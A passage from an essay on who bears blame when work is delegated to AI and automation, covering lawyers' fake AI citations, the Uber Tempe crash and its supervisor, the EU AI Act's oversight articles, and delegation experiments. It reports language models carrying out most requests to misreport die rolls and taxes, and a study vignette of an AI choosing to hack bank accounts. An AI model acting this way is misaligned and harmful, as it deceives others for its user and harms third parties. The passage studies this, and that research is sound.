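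Under the deterrence condition, a penalty should work if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the lawyer saves by not checking. Suppose a brief has 20 citations that take five minutes each to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Skipping the checks saves $500 of time. A $3,000 fine deters this only if the chance of paying it is above one in six. In 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern for ChatGPT's citations, and he had to serve 90 days of the suspension. Someone earning $160,000 a year would lose about $40,000, so a chance of just over one in 80 would be enough to deter them.

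Courts in Oregon have tried fixed fines of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, which ComplexDiscovery describes as "predictable costs". In a dispute over a family winery, the fines for 15 fake cases and eight fake quotations came to $15,500, but two lawyers owed $110,204 in total once the court added the other side's legal fees. The legal fees probably deter lawyers more than the fines do, since a lawyer can budget for a fixed fine.

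### Checking a citation and checking a week's work

Checking that a case exists takes a minute or two. When a New York lawyer claimed she had manually checked her citations, the judge answered that such a check "would have instantly shown" the fakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have looked up his citations.

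Checking that a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read the case. In one federal appeal, a lawyer used a research tool made for lawyers. Every case he cited was real, but three of the quotations were invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found errors of this general kind in 17% to 33% of answers from such tools.

A human check can also fail to stop invented quotations. In a lawsuit over federal layoffs, a partner told the judge that he had drafted a motion with Claude and sent it to an associate for fact-checking. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that invented quotations still reached the court.

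Even so, checking legal citations thoroughly doesn't take long. After the Alabama case, Butler Snow paid another firm to look for more fakes. Twenty-eight lawyers checked over 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no others. That is about seven citations per filing, which would take little more than half an hour to check at five minutes each.

The engineer with 40 code changes a day would need the whole week to give each one even a quick review. A lawyer can check a citation against the official text of the published decision, but the engineer may have nothing comparable for a code change. Opposing lawyers are also paid to find mistakes in a brief, while few companies pay anyone to look for mistakes in their own agents' work.

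Checking a sample saves time, but it works only for common errors. Five citations chosen at random from the New York trademark brief would have included at least one of the 14 fakes about three times in four. If only one citation in 60 had been false, checking five would have found it one time in twelve. The pottery shop could have discovered its mistake by comparing a handful of the 400 refunds with the courier's emails, but a sample would probably miss an agent's single disastrous payment.

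The shop could make its agent's work easier to check by requiring each refund to link to the courier's email with the delivery date. Ruth could then verify a refund almost as quickly as a lawyer can look up a case. She would have to open the email herself, because asking the agent whether the date is right would repeat Schwartz's mistake.

Much of what agents do has no such record. A person who signs for a week of that work can honestly certify only the limits she set, the tests she ran and the samples she read.

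## The Uber crash in Tempe and the supervisor who was blamed

Someone who supervises a moving car may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake, unlike a lawyer, who can check a citation before signing a brief. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. It was the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's supervisor, was behind the wheel. A court later sentenced her to probation, while prosecutors found no grounds for a criminal case against Uber.

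### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, had access to the car's data and video. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit.

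| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Nothing, because she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Nothing |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Detected an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
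| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It normally predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded that history whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg as she walked steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

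Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Whenever avoiding a crash seemed to require braking harder than 0.71 g, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If braking at up to 0.71 g still couldn't prevent the crash a second later, the software would not brake harder just to reduce the impact.

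When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. According to the police, it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, stopping from 43 mph takes about 68 feet. This rough estimate ignores the time brakes take to engage, but it suggests that if the car had braked fully at once, it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at a much lower speed.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

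### What Vasquez was doing

Uber required Vasquez to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that she had put her phone there. On the first loop of the route, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

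Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show no such activity. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Reading work messages may be easier to forgive than watching a show, but Uber's rules banned using a phone at the wheel for either purpose.

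The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from the crash site. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

### What Uber had failed to do

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then moved the recording to a tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to tap the tablet. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers, according to Fortune (2019).

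Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that Robbie Miller, a manager, warned the unit's top executives five days before the crash that the software was dangerous and the operators poorly trained. According to Fortune (2018), Miller wrote in his email that in February a car was "damaged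 nearly every other day". Uber recorded only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so Miller was probably also counting minor damage.

Uber corrected many of these failings within nine months. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and braked in time. But by then the company was testing only at 25 mph or less, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so it had also made the driving task much easier.

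### One prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement avoided a court ruling on who is liable when an autonomous car kills someone.

Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they handed the decision on charges to a neighbouring county's attorney. She replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the question of other charges to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

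In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

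Both sides could cite the NTSB's findings. The agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, and no one may use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. But "probable cause" sounds like a verdict, and news reports described Vasquez's inattention as the main cause.

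Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, and the company paid a settlement and closed its Tempe operation, laying off Vasquez. But prosecutors charged only Vasquez, not the people who had chosen to delay the brakes or remove the second operator.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish applied the term to human operators who absorb the blame for a technological system's failure, and so protect the system, although they had only limited control over it. Hu and Rong present the Tempe crash as an example. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), Longo expects rescue workers who supervise drone swarms to be blamed in the same way, because blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation assigns responsibilities explicitly.

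Whether Elish's idea fits this case depends on whether Vasquez had too little control and whether blaming her protected anyone else. The case that she had enough control is strong. She could have taken over the car immediately by touching the brake or the wheel. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She knew the rule about phones, and True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine feature about her, describes a poster in Uber's garage that read "It Can Wait" and showed a driver staring at a phone. She chose to stream a show, and if she had been looking ahead, Herzberg would probably have lived.

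The case for Vasquez is that Uber designed a job that people can't do reliably for hours at a time, then removed everything that would have made a lapse survivable. The NTSB itself called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Visual Expert, a website on human perception, argues that the agency contradicted its own analysis by describing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming a supervisor's inattention as the cause. This is a fair complaint about the order in which the NTSB listed the causes, but the charge of contradiction seems too strong, since a lapse can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a death.

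A more conscientious operator might have brought no phone and glanced at the tablet to record an unusual event, as Uber required. If she had looked down for two seconds just as the car left the curve, she would have used up all the time the NTSB allowed for starting to brake. Most people would not want to prosecute her, but Uber's design would have been just as dangerous, and the software would have done the same thing.

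Vasquez is therefore an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had more control than Elish's definition suggests and misused it. The idea better describes who was punished. Uber had made its operator the only reliable way of stopping the car in an emergency, and when that safeguard failed, prosecutors charged only her.

### Why people supervise automation badly

Steering and braking keep a driver's attention on the road, but the operator of a self-driving car has nothing to do for most of a shift except wait for a failure. The NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship, and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

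People detect fewer failures in a system that seldom fails, because they have learned from experience that looking away is safe. Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Less than half an hour before the crash, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on Mill Avenue without incident.

The supervisor then has very little time to act. She must notice the hazard, decide that the car is not going to deal with it, and take over. An ordinary driver skips the second step because she knows whether she is braking. An operator who intervenes at every doubtful moment ruins the test, and Uber expected its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent. That leaves a short interval between intervening too early and too late. The car's alert sounded too late to help, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

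Similar problems affect people who supervise agents in offices, though usually more slowly. Colin, who saw 160 normal-looking refunds on his screen and went to bed, had probably watched the pottery shop's agent do nothing wrong on many earlier nights.

These limits explain Vasquez's behaviour but don't fully excuse it. Nearly everyone's mind would wander after an hour of monitoring, but starting a television show before leaving the garage is a choice. Complacency mainly explains why that choice seemed safe.

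### When oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks lawmakers also rely too heavily on human supervisors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by reassuring the public and making faulty systems seem acceptable. When a system fails, the agency that bought it and the company that sold it can blame the employee who was meant to catch the error.

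Arizona's rules illustrate Green's point, although they concerned private cars. An executive order signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars could bring themselves to a reasonably safe stop if the system failed. The requirement didn't apply to companies that kept a person in the car, so Uber submitted no statement. Vasquez's presence thus exempted Uber from one of the state's few safety requirements, though nobody had checked whether one person could do the job.

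Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. The NTSB similarly recommended that Arizona require each developer of self-driving cars to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a permit.

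Green's proposal would keep a system out of use until the agency had made its case. I think people misread it when they object that imperfect oversight still catches some errors, and that a rule demanding proof could leave systems running with no human watching. The objection has more force where an unaided person would make even more mistakes than a badly supervised machine, but an agency in that position ought to be able to show that.

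### When blaming a supervisor is fair

It is fair to blame a supervisor only if she has information that shows when something is going wrong, enough time to respond, the authority to stop the system, and the competence to know what to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act, have enough control to do it, and be given time and resources by her organisation. They warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so, which creates only an illusion of control.

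The European Union's AI Act covers much of this list. Article 14 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 specifies whom deployers must put in charge of overseeing them.

| Condition | Vasquez | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Had a clear view of the road, but no useful warning from the car | Article 14: overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and detect anomalies |
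| Time | Two to four seconds if she was watching, about one second once she looked up | No explicit requirement; Article 26 asks for "necessary support" |
| Authority | Could take over at any moment, but could not restore the brakes or the second operator | Article 14: overseers must be able to override or stop the system; Article 26: they must have the necessary authority |
| Competence | Three weeks of training and 73 trips on the route | Article 26: overseers must have the necessary competence and training |

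The Act never plainly states an obvious requirement, that overseers must have enough time. A company could give a trained employee a stop button and full authority, then assign her 400 decisions an hour. A regulator might object that nobody working at that speed can oversee a system "effectively", as Article 14 requires, or that she lacks the necessary support. But the company would find it much harder to defend itself if the Act stated the requirement.

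Article 14 addresses overreliance on machines only weakly, by requiring a design that lets overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Awareness probably wouldn't have kept Vasquez's eyes on the road for a whole shift. The chiming camera that Uber installed later is a better remedy because it doesn't depend on the operator noticing her own inattention.

The two articles apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for hiring staff or assessing creditworthiness. They would cover an AI recruiter that rejects everyone whose name begins with B, but not the pottery shop's refund agent. They would not have directly covered the Tempe car either, even in Europe, because the EU regulates vehicles mainly through separate approval rules.

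These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A company that breaks them will risk a fine. But the Act does not require courts to excuse an overseer whose employer denied her what she needed.

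Vasquez had enough of all four to deserve some blame for using her phone, but she had no authority over the decisions that had made her the last safeguard. Under Davies's test, people answer for what they could have changed, so she would answer for not watching the road, and Uber's managers for the brakes and the empty passenger seat.

### Meat shields and paid responsibility

Kyle Kingsbury expects companies to create more jobs like hers, perhaps without admitting it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he calls the people in these jobs "meat shields", meaning that they are accountable for the AI systems they supervise. Some will answer only to their employer, as when Meta hires people to review the decisions of automated moderation systems. Others will answer to outsiders, like the lawyers whom judges punish for invented citations. Companies may also find it convenient to blame a subcontractor.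 Kingsbury's example is Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer whose 2025 newspaper reading list recommended books that AI had made up.

He also includes data protection officers, whom European law requires many organisations to appoint. They seem a poor example, because the law forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise them for doing their job, and keeps the organisation responsible for complying. They show how a legislature can create a named role without making its holder a scapegoat.

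An obvious reply to Kingsbury is that many professionals are paid to accept accountability for work they did not do. A ship's captain answers for a helmsman's mistake, and a senior engineer signs drawings that junior colleagues produced. Nobody calls them meat shields, and many are proud of the responsibility. If an adult understands the risk and accepts the pay, it is not clear why supervising an AI agent should be different.

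The arrangement is not wrong in itself, as the reply says, but captains can refuse to sail and engineers can refuse to sign, usually without ending their careers. Their professions also have long experience of what goes wrong and how often, so they know roughly what they are accepting.

Someone who agrees to answer for a new kind of agent may not know how likely they are to lose their job over its mistakes. Suppose a company offers an engineer an extra $10,000 a year to be accountable for its agents, and dismissal would cost her $150,000 in lost earnings. If she has a 2% chance each year of being dismissed over an agent's mistake, her expected loss is $3,000 and the offer is generous. If the chance is really 10%, her expected loss is $15,000 and she is underpaid. The company has the test results and incident reports, so it can judge the risk much better than she can. Miller's warning about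 Uber's cars went to top executives nine months after Vasquez took the job, so she could hardly have considered it when she accepted.

Fair pay and full information would settle matters between the company and its employee, but other people also bear the risk, and Herzberg had not agreed to it. A well-paid operator who could not keep her attention on the road for a whole shift would have protected Herzberg no better than a badly paid one.

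## Experiments on delegation and blame

Nobody can rerun the Tempe crash with Vasquez driving an ordinary car, so nobody can tell from the case how much the software changed her behaviour or her punishment. Experiments can make such comparisons by having some people do a task themselves while others delegate it. Researchers have used them to ask whether people behave worse when they delegate, whether they feel less responsible, and whether others blame them less. These answers can differ. For example, a manager might set up an agent with good intentions and feel terrible about the result, yet escape blame because the customers are angry with the software.

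### Cheating through a machine

The best-known experiments on behaviour are in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly. The maximum, for reporting ten sixes, was 60 cents.

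The first study had 597 participants in the United States, recruited online. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to instruct a simple program to do it in one of three ways. In the second study, 596 of the 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half of them did. The rest had to report the rolls themselves. The rates of honesty were nearly the same in both studies:

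| How participants reported the rolls | What a cheat had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Entered each number themselves | Enter false numbers | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | Specify which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | Pick examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Turn the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

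Participants who cheat by writing rules have to give the program an explicit instruction to lie, such as "when the die shows 1, report 6". Those who use the dial only set how much profit matters. The program then picks rolls at random and changes them until the total reaches a target that depends on the dial setting. The participant collects the extra money without typing a false number, and can tell himself that he only asked for profit. Köbis and colleagues think people often stay honest because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way.

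Similar instructions are common in business. Köbis and colleagues mention rental-pricing software that was marketed with the promise of "every possible opportunity to increase price" and engaged in unlawful price fixing. A landlord who buys such a product doesn't have to ask anyone to fix prices.

The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the reported totals, but random settings would have raised those totals too. They also had not expected honesty to fall to 75% among people who wrote rules, since rules leave no room for ambiguity. One possible reason is that a person writing rules has to decide to lie only once, while someone reporting the rolls has to decide each time.

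These two studies compare using a machine with doing the task oneself, so they can't show whether a human assistant would have had the same effect. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more than the human. In a version about taxes, there was a small difference. On average, participants wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85%.

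The human agents were much less likely than the machine agents to carry out dishonest requests. Although the researchers paid the human agents more for doing what the instructions intended, they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible across the two tasks. Four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

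One of Masley's readers worried that a health insurer could replace a doctor who might refuse to deny valid claims with software that would deny them, and this result supports that worry. It also means delegation can increase cheating even if the people giving instructions are no less honest than before.

People can also delegate by choosing an agent whose past behaviour suits them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* summarises an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who picked someone to donate on their behalf tended to choose those who gave least. When Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several agents, the participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

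Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more in a game where a group must contribute enough to a common fund or risk losing what its members have kept. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that people who programmed a strategy kept aiming for the group's target even when they could revise the strategy, and that a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people who played for themselves. Committing to a plan in advance may help when people might otherwise lose patience with each other, but it doesn't help in the die-roll task, where nobody has to cooperate and cheating always pays.

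Most participants in both lines of research would rather have done the task themselves. In the third and fourth studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% said so, including most of those who had cheated. This counts against the idea that people are eager to avoid blame by delegating to a machine, although the stakes were so small that few had much reason to.

### Feeling responsible for a crash

Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Their results therefore show that people cheat more when they delegate through a vague instruction, but not that they feel less responsible for the cheating.

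In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured the feeling more directly. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each one, an alarm sounded, the video stopped ten seconds later, and the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with six actions to choose from and others with four, two or one.

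In each of the first nine emergencies, the correct action was available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. The experiment therefore varied how much choice people had. It cannot show how a wrong recommendation affects their sense of responsibility, because it did not compare them with people who had received a correct recommendation in the same emergency.

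Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood less about it. Participants with two actions to choose from felt no less responsible than those with four or six.

According to the abstract, participants' ratings of the AI system and its developer did not change with the number of actions. That is true of the developer, but the results section reports a significant difference in ratings of the AI system between participants with one action and those with six. It does not make clear which group held the system more responsible.

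Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, but participants who had two or more useless actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had only one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended more on how many actions they could choose from than on whether they could have saved the drone. The evidence is imperfect, because participants answered the questions after all ten emergencies and may also have been thinking of earlier crashes they could have avoided.

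A company could therefore make an employee feel responsible for an agent's work by giving her a second button, whether or not pressing it would help. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". The reverse seems just as likely in an office. Someone whose only option is to click "approve", 400 times a day, may feel little responsibility for the decisions, even if her employer has named her as the person accountable for them.

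Removing options also did little for safety unless only one was left. People with one available action chose correctly more often in the first nine emergencies, but people with two or four did no better than people with six. If this held for real drones, a company would have to choose between getting the best results and having a supervisor who feels responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the company should then require a supervisor at all. Their participants were not trained operators, though, and no real drone could hit anyone, so a professional with only one option might still feel awful if somebody died.

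### Letting someone else choose

A delegator may feel responsible and still avoid punishment. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this with students in Zurich, who divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40, in groups of four. One player, the chooser, could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split that gave nine each to himself and a second player, the deputy, and one each to the two receivers. He could also let the deputy decide. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the other players.

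In another version, the chooser could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. The table gives the average punishment when the unfair split resulted:

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the chooser | Points taken from the deputy | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser, who could have asked the deputy | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
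| The deputy, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| The chooser, who could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Choosers who delegated to a person lost about 70% fewer points, but their deputies lost so many more that the total punishment hardly changed. Choosers who delegated to the die lost about 36% fewer points, and most of that reduction was not offset by punishing anyone else.

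The choosers seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated to the deputy when the receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating also earned the most, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The percentages come from only about 35 choosers in each version, but a further 24 groups played the game for ten rounds and behaved similarly. As they gained experience, the receivers did not punish delegation more, and the choosers delegated more often, rising from 53% of cases over the first five rounds to 66% over the last five.

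Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a simple measure of responsibility, based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair split. Let p₀ be that probability before anyone acts and p₁ the probability once the chooser has delegated. If the deputy then picks the unfair split, the probability becomes 1, and their shares of the responsibility are

chooser: (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

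deputy: (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose an observer initially thinks the unfair split has a 50% chance, and that a deputy would choose it 60% of the time. Delegating raises the probability from 50% to 60%, and the deputy's choice raises it from 60% to 100%, so the chooser bears 20% of the responsibility and the deputy 80%. If delegating lowers the probability, the chooser bears no responsibility. This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of the players' intentions and 21% for a measure of how unequal the outcome was.

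The measure counts only what people do. If a die had the same 60% chance of picking the unfair split, the die would bear no responsibility and the person who chose to roll it would bear all of it. How much blame falls on someone who delegates to an AI agent therefore depends a great deal on whether other people see the agent as more like a deputy or more like a die.

### When the deputy is an AI

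People often blame an AI agent much as they would blame a person. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much blame the AI system and its user each deserved, from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
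|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it decided to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user who set only a goal received far less blame, which would help someone who turned the dial towards profit and hoped nothing would go wrong. But the user in the first story ordered a crime, and most people would blame him more than someone who asked for money even if a human assistant had done the hacking. So these ratings don't show that blame drops more when the work is delegated to an AI than to a person. The user in the second story also had an innocent aim, so it is unclear how participants would have judged a user who suspected what the agent might do.

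Participants did not treat the AI entirely as a person either. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than they had seen the AI in the same role. Mentioning the developer did not affect their view of the AI, but it made them see the user as less of a cause, which looks like a small version of the problem of many hands.

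*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that AI offers special protection from blame. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A separate group of 633 Americans then decided how much of their own money to spend on punishing the decision-makers, who lost three points for every point spent.

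These evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.35 points when the decision-maker had received selfish advice from a person and 4.33 when the advice came from the AI. Selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth, regardless of its source. The evaluators rated selfish decision-makers as more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person, but this did not affect the punishment.

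Ignoring good advice had the opposite effect. Evaluators spent about six points on someone who chose selfishly after the AI had recommended the generous choice. A manager who overrides an agent's warning might be treated similarly.

Leib and colleagues used real money and compared AI directly with people, so their result is more convincing than one based on ratings of a story. But their decision-makers only received advice and made the choice themselves, like a lawyer who files a brief that ChatGPT helped write. A manager who lets an agent act overnight has given up more control, and people may judge her differently.

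It is also uncertain whether people delegate to AI to avoid blame. In the paid games of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants let a language model decide for them at least 20% of the time in every situation. The study suggests avoiding blame as one possible motive. But participants who delegated also avoided writing a justification, so some may have wanted less work. When deciding whether to trust another player, 51% delegated if others could see that they had, and 55% if others could not. People who mainly wanted others to blame the AI should have delegated more when it was visible.

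An obvious extension of Bartling and Fischbacher's game would let the chooser delegate to a person, a die or an AI agent, and let the people who lose money punish the chooser. None of these AI studies does this. Carro and Lagnado's participants lost nothing, and in the experiment by Leib and colleagues, a charity lost the money.

### Blame that moves to the victim

An AI system cannot be a defendant in court, which creates a problem when jurors blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four invented accident cases involving generative AI. In one case, a cloned voice convinced a family that a relative had been kidnapped. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could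 not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

At first, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. When they had to reassign that fault, they gave part of it to the victim or the user, and not only to the company, in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without being told about the law, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds on reflection.

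Shifting even a little blame to the victim can cost them a lot of money. Suppose a juror assigns 60% of the blame for a $100,000 loss to the company, 10% to the user and 30% to the AI, then moves five percentage points from the AI to the victim. The victim would receive $95,000 under comparative negligence, which reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, but nothing under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim with any fault.

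Jurors probably can't be relied on to correct for this. In the last part of the experiment, a calculator showed them how their percentages would affect the payment, but they rarely moved anyone across a legal threshold. Shifting blame to a user with no money can also leave the victim unpaid. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that when a company or person carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, the victim should be able to collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. This would not restore compensation lost because a juror had blamed the victim. The jurors worked alone online, while a real jury hears evidence and discusses it, which might reduce shifts in blame or make them worse.

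### Less blame and less responsibility

These experiments measure what people feel and whom they punish, and people can be wrong about both. The drone supervisors felt responsible for a crash that none of them could have prevented, and some jurors assigned fault to something that could not legally be at fault.

In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, a chooser who delegated took a risk with other people's money, but the receivers still had some chance of a fair split, so it seems reasonable to punish him less than one who took the unfair split himself. That doesn't explain why the punishment differed between the deputy and die versions. Deputies chose the unfair split 40% of the time, the same rate the die was set to. The researchers asked people to guess the deputies' rate, and the average guess was 34%. The chooser had therefore done much the same thing in both versions, yet he lost more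 than twice as many points when there was no deputy to punish.

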